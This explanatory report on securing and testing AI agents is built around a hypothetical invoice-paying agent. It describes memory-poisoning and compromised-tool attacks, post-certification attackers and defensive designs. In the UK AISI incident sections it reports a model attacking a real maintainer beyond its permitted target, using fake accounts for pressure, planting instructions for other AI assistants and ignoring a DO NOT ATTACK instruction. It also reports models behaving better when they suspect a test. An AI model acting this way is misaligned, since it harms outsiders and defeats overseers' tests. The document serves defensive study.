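Even so, CAISI argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that comparative tests can help people choose a model, because the 13 models differed sharply. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, calls prompt injection unsolved and wants NIST to develop repeatable ways of measuring resistance to it. Li and colleagues also want common benchmarks so that developers can compare defences and track progress, but they think these should include attackers who adapt.

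Repeatable tests tend to become outdated, but adaptive ones are hard to repeat. Because most researchers keep their adaptive attack programs private to prevent misuse, Kurakin and colleagues could find only one that was public and reproducible, the one that succeeded in two of 80 scenarios.

One solution is to keep renewing the test. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan ran its competition again several times in 2026 and has added a bug bounty for attacks on agents in the harnesses that customers use. It also withholds some successful attacks so that developers cannot train on all of them. A buyer comparing two invoice agents would learn more from a recent result of this kind than from a perfect score on AgentDojo's original attacks, especially if the recent result included the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded and the number of attempts allowed.

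## Will an agent behave in use as it did in the test?

Suppose the invoice agent has completed 300,000 ordinary test runs without a wrong payment and has also resisted a strong, up-to-date attacker. Those results cover one version of the agent and the mail and attacks that the testers gave it. The company may soon be running a different agent, since its model, memory, data and tools can all change. The model may also have behaved well only because it recognised the test, and a real attacker may have been waiting for the testing to end.

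### What can change after approval

A company can easily overlook a change of model, because the model usually runs on its developer's computers and the harness reaches it over the internet. If the harness is set to use the latest version, the developer can replace the model without the company doing anything. A newer model can be worse in some respects. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model matched or beat its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, on every prompt-injection test reported. But in tests of coding and computer use, with the usual production safeguards off, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. An update like this might make it easier for a dishonest clerk to misuse the invoice agent, even while making the agent harder for a thief to fool.

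Many agents also save notes between runs. The invoice agent has no memory yet, but the company might add one so that the clerk does not have to answer the same question twice. A thief could then send an email claiming that the paper supplier takes payment for large orders into a second account, ending in 8872. No payment is due that day, so the agent only saves a note. Weeks later, it uses the note when paying a genuine invoice. Anthropic warns that defences check for such attacks at the wrong moment. The email passed screening weeks earlier, and the payment looks like normal reasoning from information the agent already trusts. The same kind of error can happen without an attacker if the agent saves a wrong guess and later treats it as a fact.

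Even if nobody alters the agent, the mail it receives changes. If the company buys a German business, for example, invoices in German might go from one in 1,000 to one in five, and a failure rate measured on the old mix would no longer apply.

Changes to a remotely hosted tool are especially hard to notice. Suppose the firm that hosts the ledger starts letting suppliers log in and update their own bank details. The lookup tool keeps the same name, description and output format, and the firm considers the new feature an improvement.

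1. During testing, the lookup returns the account that the company's clerk entered for the paper supplier, ending in 3310.
2. A month after approval, the hosting firm switches on the new feature.
3. A thief who controls the supplier's mailbox requests a new password, logs in and changes the account to the one ending in 8872.
4. The thief sends an invoice for an open order, giving the same account.
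5. The agent looks up the supplier, finds that the accounts match, and pays.

The model behaved exactly as it had in the test, and the invoice contained no hidden instructions. The payment would also pass a runtime check that compares the account with the ledger. An engineer's proof that the agent pays only accounts in the ledger would still be correct, but the company had wrongly assumed that only its clerk could put accounts there. Inspecting the company's own files again would reveal nothing. The company could have avoided the loss by keeping its own copy of the bank details and having a clerk approve every change.

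A hostile operator could give the model instructions as well as wrong account numbers. Anthropic points out that a compromised tool can do this because its output goes straight into the text the model reads.

A test may be too short for some behaviour to appear. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of Claude Mythos 5, a 24-hour review before using it more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour emerged only after that review, in monitored internal use. Anthropic was most worried about long runs with network access, which are hard to test in a day.

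### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Test settings often look artificial. A pretend bank may have only three customers, or all the invoices may have the same layout. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise such signs evaluation awareness. If the model behaves differently as a result, the test is misleading.

Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models, using tools that make some of their internal activity readable. An investigator applies these tools to records of test conversations, and a judge gives a high score only if awareness of the test seems to have shaped something the model chose to do. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, that model got a high score in 43% of the records, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the card for leaving out the most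 useful information, because it gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a model cheated less when told it was being tested. The task was a honeypot, meaning that it offered the model an obvious chance to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 also cheated on another task, whose flaws nobody had planted as bait. The work took a couple of days and the main comparison used a single task, so peralice calls the findings very tentative.

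The company could try something similar with its invoice agent by running the same invoices with and without a line saying that this is a test. If the agent makes fewer mistakes with the line, its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. If the line makes no difference, the agent may still behave differently in use, because it may have recognised the test both times.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July incident

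In July 2026, a model attacked real people during a test, apparently treating them as part of it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had asked agents to hack a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the models' cyber safeguards.

UK AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside its permitted limits in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to plant instructions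 for other AI coding assistants. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if the testers had invented them. In August, the researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). They returned to the question in October, when *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information would have stopped the attack.

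In long runs, the harness normally replaces a record that has become too long for the model to read with a summary, and the model continues from there. Järviniemi and colleagues had the harness do this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the model was on the real internet.

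The researchers gave the model each edited summary, then either let it continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it direct questions about the maintainer. A simulator with no internet access made up the results of the model's tool calls, so the model could not harm anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in all 25 runs. The team counted preparing an attack as attacking. When the team also added a section saying DO NOT ATTACK, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. A company would normally put such a rule in the prompt, where the model might give it more weight.

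Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. It often cited a file of instructions for Claude in the project, though many human developers keep such a file. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, which was correct. All the clearly invalid arguments that Järviniemi and colleagues found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this a form of motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it finish its task, but they did not have the training data to check.

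Five other models also often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The result depends somewhat on the question, because when the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the rest.

The team also built 100 new simulated hacking challenges to see how common such attacks are. Each challenge had a permitted target, and the team recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

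| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in the model's reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
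| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead, and both newer OpenAI models sometimes did. Opus 4.8 reached its text limit in most of its runs, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs.

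### Two ways to read the results

Tests like these may exaggerate the danger, because a model that treats its targets as simulated has no reason to spare them. This could well be true of GPT-6 Astra, which wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. The explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5, which kept attacking even though its summary and its own answers described the maintainer as real. The attacks also went beyond the permitted target, so they broke the rules of the exercise even if everything in it was simulated.

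The opposite worry is that the tests make the newer models look safer than they are. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 almost never attacked, but they were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

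A test that finds harmful behaviour therefore seems to be better evidence than one that finds none. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking harmful behaviour seriously even when the model has described its surroundings as simulated, partly because models sometimes describe them that way in real use. They cite OpenAI's finding that this happened in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. If Opus 5.5 completed 300 test runs without harmful behaviour, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its rate of such behaviour at about 1%, but only if the model behaves the same way when it does not suspect a test.

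These were all hacking challenges, and Järviniemi and colleagues offer no evidence about other kinds of work, so the percentages are very weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would misbehave. But the gap between answers and behaviour is a good reason not to assess an agent by asking it what it would do. An agent might answer that it would never pay an unverified account, then pay one while trying to clear the backlog.

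### Realistic tests and contained tests

Testers can make a test harder to recognise by making it more like real use, with real websites, accounts and people. But this also makes the test more dangerous. UK AISI's July test had a real internet connection, which is how a real developer became a target.

A contained test is safer but easier for the agent to recognise as a test. Järviniemi and colleagues ran their replays in a simulator, and GPT-6 Astra suspected a simulation so often that they excluded the model from their main analysis of the incident.

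Containment can also fail by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. The models' actions were much more excusable than Mythos 5's in July because they had been misinformed, but the outsiders were no safer.

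In November 2026, the Australian government published guidance on this problem, *Securing AI testing environments*. It is for organisations testing the cyber abilities of AI models and agents, especially when the agents can run code or use credentials and networks, or when testers have switched off the models' safeguards. It recommends that testers work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions and network access. It also advises them to limit the agent's permissions, give it short-lived credentials they can quickly revoke, and practise shutting the test down in an emergency.

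The guidance also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The three attacks that came after a DO NOT ATTACK instruction support this advice. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in its cyber tests.

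Any restriction might help a model recognise a test, but some are much less visible than others. An agent will soon discover that it has no internet connection, but it usually can't tell that its password will stop working at six o'clock. Testers of the invoice agent could open a real bank account containing £50 and have the bank block transfers to anyone but the testers. The account would look ordinary to the agent unless it tried to pay someone else, and it could lose at most £50.

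### An attacker who waits

An attacker who can interfere with an AI agent may leave it alone until it has passed its test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) compares this problem to that of some diesel cars, which had software that reduced their emissions during official tests and let them rise again on the road.

In Singh's model, an evaluator watches a series of runs and records whether each ends in a harmful event, such as a wrong payment. If the record is good enough, the evaluator issues a certificate. The argument assumes that:

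- the evaluator sees exactly what a clean, unattacked agent would produce for as long as the attacker does nothing
- the attacker can tell when the evaluator has issued the certificate
- the evaluator cannot withdraw the certificate, and nobody inspects the runs that follow
- the attacker still has access to the agent after certification, and can make harmful events more likely.

The number of extra harmful events to expect after certification, compared with an agent that nobody attacks, is then at least

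H(v − p)(1 − γ).

The certificate allows H runs. In each run, a harmful event has probability v if the attacker interferes and p if he does not. The evaluator must certify a clean agent with probability at least 1 − γ, so γ is the highest acceptable chance of wrongly refusing one.

In the proof, the evaluator cannot distinguish the agent from a clean one while the attacker does nothing, so the agent passes with probability at least 1 − γ. The attacker then interferes in every run, and each run adds v − p expected harmful events. The expected total added over H runs is therefore H(v − p) multiplied by the probability that the agent passed.

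Suppose the certificate allows 1,000 runs, the attacker can raise the chance of a wrong payment by 10 percentage points, and the evaluator accepts a 5% chance of refusing a clean agent. Then

1,000 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.05) = 95,

so the company should expect at least 95 extra wrong payments from such an attacker. At 10,000 runs a day, 1,000 runs take less than two and a half hours.

The number of test runs does not appear in the formula. More runs would lower the 3/n limit but would not affect an attacker who has not yet started. A stricter evaluator could refuse more agents, but even refusing half the clean agents would only reduce the 95 to 50.

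Singh tested the idea in AgentDojo's simulated bank, using GPT-4.1 mini, an old and fairly weak model. After each of 48 assessments, all of which led to a certificate, the agent did the same four tasks twice, once with an attacker planting instructions in its tool results and once without. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 96 of the 192 attacked tasks and in none of the 191 others that finished. One task without an attack timed out, and Singh cautiously counted it as a violation. The runs with an attacker therefore had an average of 1.98 more violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval from 1.67 to 2.29. The 48 clean assessments had not revealed this weakness, though a current model would probably resist more of these attacks.

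Keeping the certificate secret may not help much. In another experiment, a language model played the attacker and received only unreliable hints about whether the assessment had ended. On average, it estimated a 7% chance that the assessment was over while it was still running, and a 74% chance afterwards. It caused 2.07 violations per eight tasks after certification, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. This increase is less certain than the main result, because when Singh counted the unfinished runs in the way least favourable to the finding, the difference shrank from 0.67 to 0.28 and the interval included zero.

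### What continued monitoring changes

The bound no longer applies if someone continues to monitor the agent and can withdraw approval. Singh's monitor counts violations after certification and compares the count with what a clean agent, or agents with a range of higher violation rates, might produce. The monitor permanently stops the agent when the evidence for a higher rate is strong enough.

Without the monitor, the attacker caused an average of 12.00 violations per 24 tasks. With it, the average fell to 3.81, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule and could see its current reading. The monitor stopped the agent in 45 of 48 attacked deployments and raised no alarms in 48 deployments without an attack.

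Part of this improvement comes from the agent carrying out fewer tasks, an average of 12.21 instead of 24.00. The violation rate among the tasks it carried out also fell, from 50% to about 31%, perhaps because the attacker sometimes held back to avoid an alarm. Nearly four violations before the agent stops could still be very expensive if each is a large payment that the bank can't reverse.

The monitor also needs prompt, reliable information about whether each run went wrong. In Singh's simulation, a program checked this after every task. The invoice company might find out about a wrong payment only when the real supplier complains a month later, after the agent has completed another 300,000 runs.

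### Where the assumptions fail

Few companies would use an agent for long without looking at what it does. Suppliers complain when they haven't been paid, accountants check bank statements, and a manager can switch the agent off. So in practice, H is the number of runs before somebody notices a problem and acts. Having that limit is much better than an unlimited certificate, but H can still be large because a fast agent can complete many runs before anyone acts.

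An ordinary thief also can't interfere in every run. If he can affect only one run in 100, the expected number of extra wrong payments in the example falls from 95 to about one. An attacker who controls the hosted ledger might affect every run, so the full bound is more relevant to a compromised supplier than to a stranger sending invoices.

Singh's evaluator observes only the outcomes of the agent's runs. Inspecting the agent itself might reveal a dormant backdoor. Testers who planted their own malicious instructions might find that the agent obeys them, and refuse to certify it before anyone attacked it. In the AgentDojo experiment, where half the attacks worked, a simple attack test would probably have been enough to reveal this weakness.

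Other assumptions are quite realistic. A thief outside the company can send nothing, which leaves the system behaving exactly as if it were not under attack. He can tell that the agent is in use when it answers suppliers' emails, and he keeps his access for as long as it reads mail from strangers.

The bound falls to zero if the attacker can't make harm more likely, because v and p are then equal. Limiting the payment tool to accounts in a ledger that suppliers cannot edit would nearly achieve this for payments to a thief's account. A thief would then gain nothing by waiting until after the test to attack.

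## How does limiting an agent's tools change what can be established?

If a company's payment tool cannot send money to a thief's account, the company keeps its money even when the model does everything the thief wants. The company can then work out the worst the model could do with the access it has, without predicting what it will choose. Anthropic recommends this approach in its reply to NIST. Companies often ask whether a model can be compromised, but Anthropic thinks it is more productive to ask "what is the scope of damage if it is?"

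An analyst can assume that the attacker writes every tool call and then, for each harmful outcome, look for something outside the model that would prevent it, such as a check in the payment tool's code, a password the agent doesn't have or a limit set by the bank. An instruction in the prompt doesn't count, because the model might ignore it.

The answer doesn't depend on the model, so it still holds if the developer replaces the model, somebody invents a better attack, or the model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Finding the answer also requires no trial runs, except perhaps to test the code that enforces the limits.

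### The invoice agent with four levels of access

The invoice agent currently has full access to its four tools. The company could choose three more limited versions:

- **Read-only.** The agent can read mail and look up suppliers. It gives the clerk a list of payments to make.
- **Approved payees under a cap.** The payment tool accepts a supplier's name and an amount, takes the account number from the ledger, and refuses to exceed a daily total. The email tool can send only a standard payment notice to the supplier's address in the ledger.
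- **Separate reading and paying.** One model reads the mail but has no tools. It fills in a form with an order number, an amount and an account number. Another component sees only the form and makes the payment.

| Version | Harm that remains possible | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | The agent empties the bank account, emails suppliers' bank details to strangers, or sends fraudulent messages from the company's address | The bank enforces its own limits |
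| Read-only | The clerk pays a thief because the list is wrong, the agent leaves out invoices, or confidential text escapes through a ledger search | The agent's mail login cannot send or delete anything, and no other tool can change anything |
| Approved payees under a cap | The agent pays suppliers too much, too early, twice or not at all | Only the clerk can change the ledger, the agent has no other route to the bank, the cap counts all runs together, and the tool's code is correct |
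| Separate reading and paying | The agent pays an account number that a thief got into the form, up to the bank's limit | The reading model has no tools, and the form accepts only numbers, so no instructions can pass through it |

An agent with read-only access can still leak data. Every ledger search sends text to the outside firm that hosts the ledger, so a compromised agent could put the contents of a confidential email in a search. The clerk's screen could also leak data. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) mentions attacks in which a chatbot's reply includes an image from the web. The user's computer requests the image when it displays the reply, and the image's address can contain stolen data.

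The cap provides less protection than the list of payees, which rules out payments to a stranger's account. Suppose the company's genuine payments total about £4 million a day, so it sets the daily cap at £5 million. If nobody notices a problem for three days, the agent could send up to £15 million to suppliers who are not owed it. Most would presumably return the money, but a dishonest supplier might not. The company can't lower the cap much without blocking genuine payments.

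Separating reading from paying stops instructions in an email from reaching the component that makes payments, but the account number could still be wrong. The company should therefore also use a list of approved payees and remove the account number from the form. A thief could then collect money only by controlling an approved account.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues generalise this approach. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six ways to build such agents.

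| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the choice, if he can write or alter the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content passed to those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about his own document |
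| Dual LLM | One model plans and can use tools but never sees untrusted text, while another reads the text but has no tools | Change the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program for the task, and ordinary software runs it | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence anything the model derived from the prompt before its removal |

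One of their examples is an agent that finds this month's invoices among a user's files and emails them to the accounts department. In a naive design, instructions in a malicious file could lead the agent to send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still be misclassified as an invoice and emailed to the accounts department, but its author could have got it sent there by writing a real invoice.

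The patterns offer less protection when the agent has to pass on free text. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to reply to a message from an attacker. Even if the planning model never sees the message, the model that drafts the reply does, and hidden instructions could make it encode confidential information in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend combining several patterns.

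### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-LLM pattern with a record of where every value came from. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe and extend it in *CaMeLoT*. For the invoice agent, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the clerk's instruction, which CaMeL trusts, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the mail, extracts the invoice details, looks up the supplier and makes the payment.
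2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call the tools.
3. When the program needs details from an attachment, the interpreter gives the text to a second model that has no tools. This model returns the order number, amount and account number.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tags and allows or denies the call.

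The doctored invoice might still cause the second model to return the account ending in 8872. But the tag records that this number came from an email, so a policy that requires a trusted account number will block the payment. The email can't add a step to the program either, because the planning model finished writing it before anyone opened the email.

CaMeL checks its policies while the program runs. Nikolaou and colleagues check many of them earlier, by converting the program into a finite set of states and having a model checker examine every path through them. One of their rules for payments is

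AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path". Under the rule, whenever the program sends money, neither the recipient nor the amount may come from untrusted data. The model checker treats every loop as able to repeat any number of times, so it covers every possible run but may reject some safe programs. If it finds a violation, it returns the path that leads to it, and the planning model tries to repair the program before any tool has run.

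The team could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for the AgentDojo benchmark in this way. The other six depend on facts available only during the run, such as who currently has access to a shared file. The checks still happen after the user makes a request, not before deployment. But the clerk gives the invoice agent the same instruction every morning, so the company could probably save one checked program and reuse it.

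### FIDES

A program written in advance doesn't suit every task, because the right next step may depend on what the agent finds. In 2025, Microsoft researchers built FIDES, which lets the planning model choose one step at a time. FIDES labels data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it (Costa, Köpf et al., *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

When FIDES combines data, the result is untrusted if any part was untrusted, and only people who could read every part may read the result. If Alice, Ben and Carol may read one document, and Ben, Carol and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carol may read a summary of both.

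FIDES hides untrusted text from the planning model by storing it under a variable name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool, or have a second model that has no tools extract information from it. It can also read the text itself, but FIDES then labels the whole conversation as untrusted and restricts what the agent can do next. Policies can require that a consequential action come from a trusted conversation, that everyone who receives the data has permission to read it, or both.

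These labels can be very strict. Suppose the agent extracts a supplier's name from an email and uses it to look up an account number in the ledger. FIDES labels the account number untrusted too, because untrusted data influenced the search. A policy that accepts only trusted account numbers would then block every payment.

The company could avoid this by starting from the ledger. For each open order, the agent would ask the second model whether the mailbox contains a matching invoice, and the model could answer only yes or no. The account and amount would come from the ledger, so an email could influence only whether the company pays that order. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy may accept such answers, since a single yes or no is unlikely to carry an attack.

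But yes-or-no answers add up, and twenty of them can distinguish about a million possibilities. When *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen, it had to give the planning model yes-or-no values, because the model would otherwise have had no information about its surroundings. The paper's design limits the number of steps, because an unlimited series of answers would eventually reveal everything on the screen to the model.

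Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can prevent explicit flows of confidential data, such as copying a secret into an email, but they don't claim that it prevents every leak. Suppose the agent sends a supplier a payment notice only when a confidential credit note is favourable. A supplier who receives no notice learns something about the note, although the agent never sent any of the note's text.

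CaMeL and FIDES both protect against an outsider who controls some of the data the agent reads. Both rely on the user, the planning model and the tools' code being trustworthy. Neither would stop a dishonest clerk, or help if the firm that hosts the ledger returned false account numbers with a trusted label. They also don't prevent ordinary mistakes by the model.

### The cost in completed tasks

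In Costa and colleagues' tests of FIDES with GPT-4o, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 152 times against an unprotected agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never with the checks on. The team excluded some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successes, including cases in which the policy allowed the action or the attack only changed the wording of a message. A buyer might reasonably count some of those. Fixed attacks are a weak test, and the main evidence for FIDES is the proof that its checks enforce the stated policy.

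The checks were expensive. Without any attacks, the agents completed these shares of their tasks:

| AgentDojo setting | Unprotected agent | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 47.6% |

The policy itself causes some of these failures. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. Other failures happened because GPT-4o made mistakes with variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model from the same period, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now well out of date, so current ones would probably do better, but even a better model can't complete a task that the policy forbids.

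CaMeL also failed many tasks in a newer test. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on all 97 AgentDojo tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and no attacks. CaMeL completed 49 tasks, and their own version, which checks the program before running it, completed 51. Both versions blocked the same 17 tasks, and both failed another 22 because the program did not do what the user wanted. The team did not run an unprotected agent for comparison, so the figures don't show how many of these failures CaMeL caused.

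Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, say such designs reduce task completion by up to 30%. But they argue that the usual comparison with unprotected agents is unfair because, in practice, those agents often have to ask a person before every consequential action. An agent with information-flow checks needs to ask only when it can't show that an action complies with the policy.

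The ranking reversed when only AgentDojo tasks that the agent could finish without asking anyone were counted. With the model o3-mini, the unprotected agent completed 24.3% and FIDES 50.1%. Prudentia, the team's own version of FIDES, completed 59.1%. It gives the planning model the policies, so the model can avoid steps that would break them. It can also ask the user to approve a document once. If a harmless email contains ten jobs, the user approves the email instead of each job.

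This argument is good for companies that require approval for every action, but weaker for those that would have let the agent run unattended. It also assumes that people approve only safe actions. *APPA* (2026) tries to reduce the drawback in a different way. After its monitor blocks a call, it finds permitted ways to continue, so the agent doesn't have to abandon the task or guess.

### Choosing permissions for each task

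A simpler approach is to leave the agent's design alone and give it only the permissions its current task needs. Noyan (2026) tested this in September with 600 synthetic office tasks from six departments of an imaginary company. The agents could have up to 15 permissions, such as reading a database or sending external email.

Noyan's system has three layers. Each department has a fixed limit on what its agents may ever do. A small language model then reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. Finally, fixed rules forbid certain pairs of permissions. The agent receives only the permissions that all three layers allow.

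Noyan measured exposure by weighting each permission from 1 to 3 by risk, so that granting all 15 scores 31. On the 100 tasks reserved for testing, the department ceilings removed 27.9% of this exposure on average, and adding the task model raised the figure to 84.4%. But removing a permission that a task needs also counts as a reduction, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. About 23% of the tasks were left without at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should keep this share below 10% while granting few unnecessary permissions, and none of the settings achieved both.

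The rules about pairs are meant to stop an agent from reading sensitive data and sending it out, or from reading hostile content and acting on it over the web.

| Forbidden pair | Permission removed | Exempt departments |
|---|---|---|
| Read a database and make web requests | Web requests | Data and Analytics |
| Read a database and send external email | External email | Security, Customer Success, Finance, Data and Analytics |
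| Read an uploaded file and make web requests | Web requests | None |

These rules had no effect when the task model was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair of permissions. Noyan then removed the task model, to simulate an attacker bypassing it, and applied the rules directly to the department ceilings. They reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but not in the others. They also blocked between 6% and 31% of the legitimate tasks in those three departments. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not need both permissions. A rule that acted only when an agent tried to use the second permission would avoid blocking most of these tasks, but Noyan did not test one.

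The invoice agent would belong to Finance, which is exempt from the rule about databases and external email because its staff write to auditors and vendors. The agent could therefore keep the two permissions it would need to leak suppliers' bank details. Limiting who can receive its emails would be more useful.

Noyan tested no attacks, and an attacker might be able to influence the description that the task model reads. The model also doesn't make its choices until a task arrives. Before deployment, the company can therefore rely only on the department ceilings and the fixed rules. The 84.4% figure is the average for ordinary tasks.

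### When the list of tools says little

Worst-case analysis is most useful when each tool does one thing. A shell can run almost any program, so an analyst learns very little from a tool list that includes "shell". Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Flowsh* that even a short command can have unpredictable effects, because it may start other programs or run a script it has just downloaded.

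Fetching a public web page is usually harmless, but the requested address can contain confidential text, which the website's owner then receives. A list of permitted websites can't distinguish harmless requests from those that leak text. Kim and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents had read-only web access but still managed to post on a public wiki and exchange messages with other agents.

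Flowsh, a replacement for an ordinary shell, records which files and websites a command reads. It checks file changes before applying them and web requests before sending them. Even without knowing in advance what a command will do, the company can know that a command which has read both a stranger's web page and a confidential file can't contact an unauthorised website without approval.

None of 19 prompt-injection attacks succeeded against Flowsh, even when the attacker could dictate the model's output after the injection. Giving the attacker that much control is close to the assumption of worst-case analysis, and makes the test much harder than AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Compared with a permissive sandbox that required approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, Flowsh completed 7.9 percentage points fewer office tasks and 9.7 points fewer tasks on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line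 work. But it needed fewer approvals per completed task, by a factor of 5.8 on the office tasks and 22.5 on Terminal-Bench.

Narrow tools can also be dangerous in combination, as in the leaks that ACaM traces. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that is allowed only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker could make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. An assessment of the worst case therefore has to cover everything the agent could do with all its tools together.

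### When the limits are wrong

An agent can comply with a policy and still do harm if the policy is wrong. A company might decide, for example, that emails to its own staff need no check. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a compromised assistant could then email a colleague asking them to approve a dangerous request or ignore a security alert. *SPA* (2026) observes that when each tool has its own policy, the guarantee depends on every policy being correct and complete.

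The labels can also be wrong. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, but somebody may have shared it more widely, which would make the label too strict. Labelling untrusted data as trusted is more dangerous. If a ledger that suppliers can edit were labelled as trusted, the checks would approve a thief's account number.

The software that enforces a limit can also have faults. The payment tool might accept part of a supplier's name and pick the wrong supplier, or two copies of the agent might each count payments against their own cap. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that even CaMeL's restricted Python has features that make strong guarantees about data flow difficult. A proof about the design doesn't rule out such faults in the code. But the code is ordinary software, usually much smaller than the agent, and engineers can test it with every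 kind of bad request without running a model.

### Harm within permission

Even correct limits, perfectly enforced, allow some actions that the owner would not want. It is difficult to prevent an outcome by removing a tool, because the agent may have another way to reach it. In Anthropic's example, the owner had withheld email, but the agent used a calendar invitation to pass on a message.

A rule about who may receive information would work better here than a rule about tools. If FIDES treated an invitation as a message to everyone invited, it could block the text when one of them had no right to read it. But if the owner didn't want the agent contacting anyone, the rule would still allow a message whose recipients were all entitled to the information.

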